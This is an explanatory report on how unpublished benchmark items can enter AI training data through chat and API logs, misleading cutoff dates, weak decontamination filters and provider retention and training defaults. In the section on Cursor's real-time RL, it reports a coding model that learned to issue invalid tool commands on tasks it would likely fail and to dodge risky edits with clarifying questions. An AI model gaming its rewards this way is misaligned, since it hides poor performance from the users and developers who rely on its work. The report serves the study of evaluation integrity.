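# Non-public training data, such as API logs, and whether a newly created benchmark is uncontaminated

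## Why is a new benchmark assumed to be uncontaminated?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. Researchers give several models the same tasks, mark the answers and publish the scores as evidence of what each model can do. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark's content into the questions, the answer key, a rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and a way of combining the marks into one number. A test item is a single question with any files or instructions that belong to it.

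Providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train language models and run them for customers. Some customers type into a chat window, and others write programs that send text through an API, the interface that a provider offers to software. Either way, the provider may keep a log of the text it receives and the model's answers.

During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned". Post-training then uses worked examples, human preferences and rewards for good answers to turn the text predictor into a useful assistant. The two stages tend to use different text. Cohere (2026), a Canadian provider, explains that pre-training relies on public information because it needs so much text, while post-training uses smaller, focused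 datasets that more often come from third parties or the provider's own annotators.

A benchmark score is useful only as an estimate of how well a model answers questions like those in the benchmark. Suppose a model can solve 60% of such questions unaided and has also memorized the answers to 20 of the benchmark's 100. It will score about 68, because it gets the 20 it remembers plus 60% of the other 80. On a fresh set of questions, it would score about 60. Truong and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on the validity of language-model benchmarks, treats contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith.

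### The date and the search

Authors who want to rule contamination out usually appeal to one of two facts about their test.

One reason is that the test is newer than the model. Every model has a training cutoff, a date after which no new data entered a given stage of its training, so that stage can't have included questions written later. *ECP-Bench* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on the marketing of films, games and music, reports its main results on titles released from 1 January 2026 onward, so that "no evaluated model could have seen the content during training". *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, labels its post-cutoff items "contamination-free". *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) restricts its main analysis to 29 problems from 2025 competitions, on the grounds that these are uncontaminated for all three models tested.

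A new benchmark is also assumed to be uncontaminated because nobody can find its items online. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests whether models can carry out the steps of an authorized break-in to a computer system, relies partly on this reasoning. Its inputs and reference outputs were unreleased before the evaluation, and outsiders would struggle to piece them together from the web. *FictionalQA* (2025) names wholly private test sets as one of the field's two usual remedies for contamination, alongside "living" benchmarks whose authors keep replacing the questions.

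Both arguments are good ones against a crawler that copies the test from a public web page, but neither guarantees that the test is uncontaminated. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) observed that researchers commonly treated them as guarantees, both for tests with restricted access and for tests built after ChatGPT's release. But providers also update models on what users type, so anyone who runs a new test on such a model may be supplying it as training data. Balloccu and colleagues call this indirect data leaking.

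### What a search can't reach

A model's training data can include both public data and non-public data, meaning text that outsiders cannot search. A test item is absent from the training data only if it is absent from both. Even a thorough web search covers only the public data. If it finds no match, the item is probably not in the public data, but the search gives no evidence about the non-public data.

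If N were tiny this would be a quibble. It isn't obviously tiny, and the providers' own disclosures show how many kinds of text go into it:

- Chat logs. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on individuals' interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding tool, subject to their settings. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) reports the same for people's conversations with Grok. Meta also lists interactions with its AI among its sources.
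- API logs. A program that tests a model through an API has to send the whole question every time, which gives the provider a chance to store it. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose human takers remember little of what they read. Whether a provider may train on these logs depends on its terms.
- Data from vendors. Anthropic lists datasets that it purchases and non-public datasets that it obtains from businesses.
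- Problems that contractors and experts write to order. OpenAI had experienced professionals create examples of real knowledge work for GPT-6 Astra, and SpaceXAI has employees and "tutors" write training data where it can find nothing suitable.
- Internal code and other company material. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes datasets that the company generates in its business operations or gets directly from its workforce. That wording is broad enough to take in internal code, though it doesn't mention code by name.

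Some sources fit under more than one of these headings. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) discloses supplemental training on anonymized workflow data from Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor's makers then scored the model on their own benchmark, CursorBench. Synthetic data, which providers generate with other models, also belongs in N. OpenAI made some of GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so text that reached an earlier model could in principle pass to a later one in altered form.

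### What a cutoff date leaves out

An argument from dates doesn't depend on searching anything, so it looks as if it should cover N too. It would, if the announced cutoff were the date of the last text to enter any stage of training. Often it's something else. The dates below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and its training summary for the same model, SpaceXAI's model card, NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-ultra-550b-a55b* (2026), and two Anthropic pages, *Claude Fable 5.1* (which also lists older models) and *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

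| Model | Cutoff | Latest training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 ("knowledge cutoff") | 6 August 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | January 2026 (pre-training) | June 2026 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | September 2025 (pre-training) | May 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 ("reliable knowledge") | July 2025 |

The gaps between the two dates range from about three to eight months. The companies disclose this openly. NVIDIA prints one date above the other, and Anthropic explains that a reliable knowledge cutoff is the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". That date is useful to a customer who wants to know whether the model covers recent news, but a benchmark author needs the training data cutoff.

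GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of column matters. OpenAI's own crawler stopped collecting data for it in about May 2026, so whatever the company gathered in June, July and early August came from other sources. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) has 25 tasks built from biomedical papers that first appeared between July and September 2026. Li and colleagues chose that window because June 2026 was the latest cutoff that any developer had reported for the eight models they tested. They list GPT-6 Astra's cutoff as 30 April, but according to OpenAI's training summary, the last data was added five weeks into the window. There is no sign that this data included any of the 25 papers. Still, the margin of safety is smaller than the listed cutoff suggests, and Li and colleagues concede that a published cutoff can't rule out earlier exposure to the material, for instance in post-training.

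Some models have no fixed cutoff date to compare with. SpaceXAI states that Grok is "continuously refined on new data" after June 2026. Google (2026) gives a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro but says it may update its models periodically after that. Meta adds data on a rolling basis. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the sources it examined, although Li and colleagues list published dates for models from the first three.

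Whether a benchmark is post-cutoff also depends on the model version being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released that June, while Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has a cutoff of June 2026. A test from March 2026 is therefore post-cutoff for Fable 5 but not for Fable 5.1. The same difference can occur within a single study. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), the 254 puzzles posted since 1 May 2026 postdate the stated cutoffs of six of the nine models but overlap with those of the other three.

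### A timeline

Suppose a provider runs a chatbot and releases two models, A and B. It announces a cutoff of December 2025 for both, and that date is accurate for their pre-training.

- 10 January 2026: a research group finishes writing 200 test items.
- 12 February: a member of the group pastes 40 of them into the chatbot to see whether the wording is clear. The account's settings allow the provider to train on chats.
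- 15 May: the group publishes the benchmark and describes it as uncontaminated.
- June: the group tests both models. Model A's training, post-training included, ended in January. Model B's post-training used a selection of user chats up to the end of April.

The group wrote every item after the announced cutoff, and a web search before 15 May would have found none of them. These are the two usual reasons for assuming a benchmark is uncontaminated, and they apply equally to model A and model B. However, model B could have learned about up to 40 of the 200 items from the February chat, which took place after model A's training was over. To distinguish the two cases, one needs to know the date of the last post-training data and the settings on one researcher's account, neither of which is in the benchmark.

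The answer would be different if the group had piloted its items on another company's chatbot, because the February chat would then have given this provider none of them. The June tests also give all 200 items to whoever trains the next model.

### Exposure, contamination and inflation

It would be a mistake to conclude that model B's score is wrong. Three separate things have to happen first.

A test item is exposed when it reaches a provider in a form the provider could store. The February chat exposed 40 items. The roughly 4.7 million leaked benchmark samples that Balloccu and colleagues count are exposures in this sense.

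Contamination means that the provider trained the tested model on the benchmark item or a close copy of it. An item that appears in an API log may never reach training, because the provider may delete the log, not select that chat, or catch the item during decontamination, the removal of known test items from training data. Decontamination works least well on altered copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic versions can survive after the exact question has been removed. Deciding how close a copy must be to count takes some judgment. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the instructions for screening training data distinguish between a direct copy, a training problem whose solution yields the test's answer, and a problem that merely uses the same method. They also include a severity scale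 from 0 (harmless to keep) to 4 (must be removed). Training on problems that use the same method is hard to distinguish from ordinary studying. This discussion leaves aside answers that a model finds by searching the web during the test, which are a separate problem with separate remedies. Han, Mankikar and colleagues documented such answers for about 3% of questions on three benchmarks in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025).

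Score inflation means that the model scores higher than it would have without the contamination. Under *FictionalQA*'s definition, a leak counts as contamination only if it raises performance. Separating contamination from score inflation is more useful here, because a model can train on an item and gain nothing, either because it could already solve the item or because the training had too little effect.

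The simplest check for inflation compares scores on items from before and after the cutoff, and the results are mixed. In the study of mathematical proofs, all three models did better on the older problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 14.4%. On *ORQA*, fourteen of fifteen models did at least as well on the newer items, though GPT-5.4 had only three newer items. Kim and colleagues saw drops of up to 19.1 percentage points on newer titles, but a model that remembers how a 2024 film performed may never have seen the test question. *Puzzling-Bench* adds that such a comparison can't separate exposure from a change in difficulty over time. All these comparisons also sort items by publication date against a stated cutoff, so an item that reached a model through a later chat log would be wrongly counted as uncontaminated.

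A correct answer on a new item also doesn't prove a leak. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, only the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers published after its cutoff. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings but still matched the direction and statistical significance of 83% of the non-null ones.

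## How does text sent to a model become training data?

In the timeline above, a researcher pasted 40 unpublished test items into a chatbot in February, and the provider later trained model B on a selection of user chats. Quite a lot has to happen between those two events, and an item can drop out at almost every point. Providers describe the process only in outline, so the sequence below pieces together several companies' accounts. Take one of the 40 items:

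1. The chatbot sends the item to the provider's computers, along with whatever the researcher typed around it. The model can't answer otherwise, so no privacy setting prevents this step.
2. The provider writes the item and the model's answer to a log. Under zero data retention it doesn't, apart from stated exceptions, and the item goes no further.
3. The log sits in storage for a set period. If the provider deletes it before copying it into a training set, the item drops out.
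4. The provider selects logs for training. It leaves out people who have opted out, discards duplicates, removes personal data and may run a decontamination filter. It may also take only a sample, so an item can drop out by chance.
5. A contractor writes a good answer to the item or ranks several of the model's answers, or software turns the user's reaction into a reward. Contractors may skip a prompt that they can't make sense of.
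6. The provider runs the training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A run may use only part of the data, and the provider may abandon it.
7. The provider releases the new model. If it never does, or if the researchers test a different model, the item has no effect on their scores.

Few test questions contain personal data, so removing it from logs does little to keep a benchmark out of training data. It could even slightly raise the risk of contamination. If the software replaces a name in a question with a placeholder, the logged copy no longer matches the original word for word, and a filter that looks for exact copies may miss it.

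### Storing a prompt without training on it

A company can store prompts without training on them. For its "Covered Models", a class that includes Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum storage period of 30 days for prompts and answers, followed by automatic deletion unless a safety investigation or a legal duty prevents it. Zero data retention is unavailable for these models unless Anthropic has expressly authorized it, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. The data is stored for safety review, and Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on it when it announced the rule, according to a passage quoted by a commenter under lebovic's forum post *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. A research group that runs a private test on such a model has exposed every item, but if Anthropic keeps its promise, the items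 it stores under this rule never get past step 3.

Anthropic stores consumer chats partly to train on them. If a user allows this, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats and coding sessions in its training pipelines for up to five years. *Updates to our consumer terms*, which introduced this longer period in 2025, applies it only to new or resumed chats. A test item in an old chat would therefore not be covered until the user resumed that chat. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days, but this doesn't change models that have already been trained on the text.

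So the length of storage is a poor guide to the risk of contamination. A provider that retrains every few hours would have plenty of time to train on a log it stores for thirty days, and a log stored for five years causes no contamination if nobody selects it for training.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), published before ChatGPT, describes in detail how OpenAI used API prompts in training. The training turned GPT-3, which merely continued a text, into InstructGPT, which did what users asked. Most of the prompts came from API customers who had tried early InstructGPT models in the Playground, a web page for typing to the API's models directly. A recurring notice told these customers that OpenAI could train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues used no data from customers who ran the API in production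 (inside their own products).

They then removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 prompts per user, and dropped training prompts that contained personal information. If one person had typed a 1,000-question test into the Playground, the cap alone would have removed at least 800 questions. If every question had followed the same paragraph of instructions, the check for shared openings might have removed nearly all the rest.

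About 40 contractors supplied the human part of the training data. The table shows how many training prompts came from each source and what happened to them.

| Dataset | From customers | From contractors | What accompanied the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,430 | 11,295 | An answer that a contractor wrote |
| Comparisons | 26,584 | 6,623 | A contractor's ranking of four to nine model answers |
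| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | No human label |

OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT on the 31,144 prompts in the last row, using the reward model to score its answers. A customer's prompt may appear in more than one row, so the sum of the rows may exceed the number of distinct prompts.

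For a benchmark author, the demonstrations are the most worrying, because they train the model to reproduce a written answer. These answers are less reliable than an answer key, since the contractors didn't have one and OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness when producing training data. When the contractors ranked answers, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A prompt can still be useful for training without a correct answer. Researchers send test items together with instructions for the task, and Balloccu and colleagues expect a model to learn more from this combination than from plain text on the same subject.

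The amounts of data were tiny by pre-training standards, but they had a large effect. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. The model had become better at following instructions, which was the aim of the training, but this isn't evidence that it had learned the answers to any test.

OpenAI used customers' API prompts to train InstructGPT. It now leaves API traffic out of training by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Customers can opt in, for example by giving feedback in the Playground.

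### The dispute over GPT-3's changing answers

In March 2022, the month the InstructGPT paper came out, Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, accused OpenAI of something much cruder. He had published some of GPT-3's sillier answers that January. He had asked it four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed and got contradictory replies, one of which was a question about whether he had a TV. On 18 March he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning each time.

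Smith then made up new questions, as he recounted in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022). On 18 March he asked GPT-3 whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and it replied that there was no definitive answer. The next day it recommended the match, and six other answers had improved in the same way. But when he changed the question slightly, to a box or a match, GPT-3 was evasive again. Smith had read about the 40 contractors, and he concluded that they were correcting the answers by hand.

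An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling the reporter Katyanna Quach that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith then accepted that he had been mistaken, according to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022). The post, on a Columbia University statistics blog, had at first taken his side and later carried a correction.

Two simpler explanations are possible. GPT-3 chose its words partly at random, so the same question could get different answers on the same day. A reader of the statistics blog asked it the campfire question several times and got both "either" and the match as answers. OpenAI had also changed the model. In *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noticed that the default was now text-davinci-002, a version with InstructGPT's training built in. That would account for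 much of the improvement between January and March.

Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The LessWrong commenter asked one of Smith's questions, about adding sour milk to grape juice, many times at the highest randomness setting and kept getting the answer that Smith had received on 19 March. That makes pure chance a less likely explanation for this question, but it is what we would expect if OpenAI had switched models between Smith's two attempts. For the overnight changes, Smith published only one answer per day, which is too few to tell whether the model had changed or the same model was varying its answers.

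The episode does not settle whether contractors rewrote GPT-3's answers or whether OpenAI trained on Smith's questions. OpenAI denied editing answers, but a company can truthfully deny that while training on the prompts it has logged. Smith's theory was hard to believe mainly because of how quickly the model would have had to be updated. One commenter on the statistics blog was "almost certain" that OpenAI wasn't updating the model from day to day.

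### Training every five hours

At least one company now updates a model faster than that. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains Composer, the model in its coding tool, on live use. RL stands for reinforcement learning, or training by rewards. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people working with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests, including CursorBench, to check that nothing has got much worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, or checkpoint, to users. Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day.

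Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gave some users the new version and others the old. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less for a response. These modest gains came from ordinary use, without anyone writing example answers.

A training cutoff is useful when there is a reasonable interval between the last training data and the test, but here that interval is only hours. Each checkpoint has its own cutoff, and the product moves to a new checkpoint several times a day under the same name. If a research group runs a test from nine in the morning to five in the afternoon on an account that permits training, its first questions could contribute to the checkpoint that answers its last ones. To claim that the test is post-cutoff, the group would need to know which checkpoint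 produced each answer.

Training on these rewards is very different from training on an answer key, however, because they favor responses that users accept, and users accept many wrong ones. If a user keeps a faulty edit because it looks fine, the model is rewarded for it. Jackson and colleagues give two examples of how far reward and correctness can diverge, both of them habits that would not help Composer on a benchmark. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it would probably fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

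Still, a tester's reactions can reveal something about the right answers. If the tester keeps the correct solutions and complains about the others, rewards based on those reactions will tend to match the answer key, even though nobody typed it in. An automated test that never reacts to the model's answers would reveal much less.

### Why filters miss test questions

Decontamination filters commonly search training text for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also appear in the test questions they have on file. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which covers synthetic textbooks as training data, flags a document that shares even one 13-word run with a test question. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, uses eight-word runs but requires more than half of the test question to match.

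Here is an invented test question, 24 words long: "A farmer sells 12 crates of pears at 9 dollars each and pays 15 dollars for the stall. How much money does she keep?" The answer is 93 dollars. Four versions of it might turn up in a log:

| Version in the log | Longest shared run | One 13-word run | Eight-word runs, over half |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step and reply with a number." Then the exact question. | 24 words | Caught | Caught |
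| "First fact: a farmer sells 12 crates of pears at 9 dollars each. Second fact: she pays 15 dollars for the stall. Question: how much money does she keep?" | 11 words | Missed | Missed |
| "12 crates of pears at 9 dollars each, 15 dollars for the stall. How much money does she keep?" | 11 words | Missed | Caught |
| "Twelve boxes of fruit go for $9 apiece at a market where a stall costs $15. What is the seller's profit?" | 1 word | Missed | Missed |

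The eight-word rule catches the shortened version because runs of at least eight words cover 19 of the original 24 words. In the version with labels between the clauses, such runs cover only 11 words, just under half.

Both rules still detect a question when instructions merely surround it. A filter that compares whole entries would miss it, as would one that measures the overlap as a share of the log entry, because a 24-word question among 200 words of instructions makes up only about a tenth of the entry. Instructions that break up the question make it harder to detect, as the second row shows. Researchers also sometimes alter questions to test whether a model can handle the change. For these reasons, Balloccu and colleagues doubt that a provider could reliably keep leaked benchmarks out of further training, especially at scale.

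A stricter filter causes false alarms. *Beyond Rephrasing* treats its counts as upper limits on real leakage because any partial overlap triggers a flag, but it also acknowledges that the filter can miss paraphrases. The alternative is to compare meanings. The cybersecurity report adds a stage that converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. This should catch the fruit seller example, but it also flags a lot of harmless arithmetic. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports many false positives from embedding searches and proposes having a language model judge the closest matches.

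Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much the published filters miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is open, for problems equivalent to test questions but worded differently, then ran the filters on the pairs they found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. All the methods together removed 10.87% of the pairs for Codeforces programming contests and 0.57% for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

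Those figures probably overstate the problem for chat logs. Spiesberger and colleagues also count a training problem as equivalent if it is more general than the test question. One of their MBPP examples, flattening a nested list, is a stock exercise that many people must have written independently. A researcher's prompt is more likely to stay close to the original wording. But even exact copies sometimes get through. Spiesberger and colleagues also found that one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark that the Olmo team reported scores on. The team has since corrected the error.

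Outsiders can rarely check a commercial model's data in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists deduplication and classification among the methods used to filter Claude Fable 5's training data, but gives no further detail. That is not enough to work out which of the four farmer questions would survive filtering.

Every filter described so far starts from a list of test questions, and a provider can't make that list for a private benchmark whose questions it has never knowingly received. In the earlier timeline, the provider finished gathering chats for model B before the group published anything, so the 40 items in the February chat looked like any other user's questions. The group could have sent the provider a copy to filter against, but that would have exposed all 200 items instead of 40.

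A provider can exclude some tests it doesn't know about by leaving out whole kinds of text. *MiST* (2026), on training models for cybersecurity, does this with synthetic data by excluding questions in a multiple-choice style. It also filters by source, using the identifiers of the software flaws and code changes from which known benchmarks draw their items, but this depends on knowing the benchmark. A provider could exclude everything that resembles an exam question without knowing the benchmark, but in chat logs this would also remove a lot of students' homework, and it would miss a private test whose tasks look like ordinary office work.

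## Which providers train on what users send them?

A provider can't filter a private test out of its training data if it has never knowingly received the test. Keeping such a test out depends on the rules about which logs the provider may train on, and these differ more between products than between companies. Providers often have opposite training defaults for a question pasted into a chat window and one sent through a paid API, even when the same model answers both.

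The table compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of late 2026. The ChatGPT defaults come from OpenAI's page on model training, last updated on 13 March 2026, and the API defaults come from OpenAI's current guide to data controls. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* covers data storage for companies. The entries for Claude draw on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and, for commercial customers, *Is my data used for model training?*. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on 23 March.

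| Product | May the provider train on it by default? | How to change that | How long the provider stores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Yes | Opt out in the settings, or use Temporary Chat | No fixed period given |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user turns the setting off | Turn the setting off, or use an incognito chat | Up to 5 years with training on, normally 30 days with it off |
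| Gemini API and AI Studio, unpaid | Yes, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | Use a project with an active billing account | No fixed period given |
| OpenAI API | No | An owner of the organization can opt in | Usually up to 30 days, but some features store data until the customer deletes it |
| Claude API | No | Send feedback or give permission | At least 30 days for the strongest models |
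| Gemini API, paid | No | No opt-in offered | "A limited period of time" |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | No | The organization can opt in | Qualifying organizations set the period |
| Claude for Work | No | Send feedback or give permission | At least 30 days for the strongest models |

SpaceXAI's training summary also lists people's conversations with Grok, so training on consumer chats isn't peculiar to these three companies.

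### Consumer chats

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had switched training on, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced new terms for the Free, Pro and Max plans in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users had until 8 October to accept the terms and decide whether Anthropic could train on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

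The revised policy allows training unless the user disables it. Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, and Wheeler as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, but a benchmark author should plan around Wheeler's, since a colleague who clicked through a pop-up in 2025 may not remember what they selected.

The companies also differ in what a user can undo. Suppose the researcher who pasted 40 test items into a chatbot in February realizes the mistake a week later. If the chatbot was Claude, turning the setting off excludes both old and new chats from future training, and deleting the chat excludes that chat. Neither step affects a training run already in progress. If it was ChatGPT, opting out late may not protect the 40 items, because OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations after the user opts out. Starting with a Temporary Chat is much safer,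 because OpenAI doesn't use those chats for training.

Feedback is another exception, even for commercial products. Anthropic doesn't normally train on text from its API or Claude for Work, but if someone reports a bug or presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, it may train on the related chat or coding session. It stores feedback from its consumer products for five years. Testers may naturally rate answers, and a thumbs-down on a wrong answer to a test question would give Anthropic the question and a hint about its answer. A group that wants to keep its items out of training can record its ratings in its own files instead.

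### OpenAI's API and the offer of free runs

Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has excluded API data from training by default. Before then, it could train on what API customers sent, as it did for InstructGPT.

The change makes little difference to a benchmark written in 2026, except that researchers may still have the old rule in mind. It matters more for older tests, because a group that ran a private test through the API in 2022 did so under terms that allowed training. OpenAI doesn't explain in its guide what it did with the logs it already held when the terms changed.

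Customers can now opt in through three settings, all of them off by default. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes them:

- Feedback: members of the organization see a thumbs-down button in the Playground, and pressing it lets them share the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files.
- Inputs and outputs: OpenAI receives the ordinary API traffic of the whole organization or of selected projects.
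- Evaluation and fine-tuning data: OpenAI receives the tests that the organization runs on its platform and the examples it uses to adapt models.

OpenAI gives eligible organizations free tokens if they share their ordinary traffic for training. They get up to a million tokens a day on larger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and up to ten million on smaller ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna. Accounts in the two lowest usage tiers get a quarter as much. The offer excludes the GPT-6 models and requests that involve tools.

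If a question takes 500 tokens and the model's answer takes 1,500, a 200-item test uses 400,000 tokens. A large account, with a million free tokens a day, could run the test twice in a day without paying. An account in the lowest tiers, with 250,000 free tokens a day, would need two days to run it once. The offer is attractive to a research group with little money, but accepting it gives OpenAI permission to train on every item.

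The offer for evaluations is smaller but more worrying. OpenAI processes up to seven evaluation runs a week for free for organizations that share their evaluation data. An ordinary API request needs only the question, but an automatic evaluation also needs a way to mark the answers, which for many benchmarks means an answer key. A shared evaluation may therefore include the questions already matched with the correct answers. If each run tests one model, an organization could run a whole benchmark on seven models in a week.

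OpenAI won't necessarily train a model on an evaluation that someone shares. Its stated uses for shared data include identifying usage patterns, measuring the quality of its models, and informing future evaluation and training. Data labeled as a test should also be easier to keep out of a training set than a question buried in a chat log, but OpenAI doesn't promise to keep it out in its description of the scheme. Anyone who accepts the free runs therefore can't describe the test as protected by OpenAI's default.

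Only an owner of the organization can change these settings. A doctoral student who runs a benchmark with the laboratory's API key may not know that the professor, or an administrator in another department, turned sharing on to save money. The owner can turn sharing on for some projects and not others, so it would be enough to run the benchmark in a project with sharing off, but someone has to ask the owner first.

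OpenAI's services for running evaluations, uploading files and processing large batches of requests keep data until the customer deletes it, even when data sharing is off. OpenAI doesn't train on this data by default, but it can keep the data long after the 30 days that apply to ordinary logs.

### Paid and unpaid use at Google

Google may use the prompts and responses of customers who use its API for free to develop its products and machine-learning technologies, and human reviewers may read and annotate them. Google doesn't use paying customers' prompts or responses to improve its products, but it logs them for a limited time to detect abuse and meet legal duties.

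Google disconnects unpaid traffic from the customer's account, API key and project before reviewers see it. This is a sensible way to protect a person's privacy, but it doesn't protect a benchmark, because the questions themselves need to stay secret. Reviewers also annotate the traffic, and Google doesn't specify what they add. If they write or correct an answer, the question could enter training with a better answer than the model gave.

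"Paid" describes the account here, so a free session can still count as paid. AI Studio, Google's web page for trying out its models, counts as a paid service if the user's account has access to a project with active billing or is a business account on Google Workspace. Two people can therefore type the same question into the same page for free and be subject to opposite rules. An API request counts as paid only if it goes through a project linked to an active billing account.

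Google's data rules also depend on the user's location. For users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Google applies its paid data rules even to free use. If a researcher in Edinburgh and another in Boston each test half of a new benchmark in AI Studio without a billing account, Google may use the Boston half to develop its models but not the Edinburgh half. If their paper reports only that they "accessed Gemini through AI Studio", readers can't tell that half the items are at risk.

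When a model uses Google Search to support its answers, Google stores the prompts, any added context and the output for 30 days, even for paid customers. It may use this data to debug and test the systems behind that feature. For paid customers, it stores and uses the data under the agreement that governs how Google processes their data.

### Zero data retention in 2026

A provider that promises not to train on API logs can still keep them, and they could later end up in a training set by mistake or after a change of policy. Zero data retention is meant to remove that risk by having the provider discard the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images that the company's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it has a legal duty to report. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, and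 it keeps the results of its safety checks. Both companies offer zero data retention only to customers they approve.

At OpenAI, ordinary API requests are eligible for zero data retention, but the evaluation, file and batch services are not. Organizations with zero data retention can't join the data-sharing schemes. However, a laboratory with zero data retention could still upload its benchmark to the evaluation service, which would leave a complete copy with OpenAI until someone deleted it.

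For Anthropic's strongest models, the arrangement changed twice within a few months.

The 30-day storage rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and first covered Claude Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) says the data is stored because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and a system that discards each request immediately can't detect the pattern. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can if, for example, an automated system flags it.

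According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic has since strengthened its promise not to train on the stored data. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it denies that the rule was meant to let it train on enterprise data, and says it has never trained on such data without explicit permission "and never will". That promise does not cover someone who tests Fable 5 through a personal Pro plan, which falls under the consumer terms, where training depends on the setting.

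In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic correctly predicted that the rule would be unpopular. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft was among the companies that restricted internal use of the models.

On 19 August OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns of misuse across a customer's related requests, and OpenAI receives only a short signal about the type of risk. With zero data retention, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In another version, OpenAI stores the text encrypted with keys only the customer holds. According to Axios, the system is for eligible businesses and API customers, so it does not affect personal ChatGPT plans.

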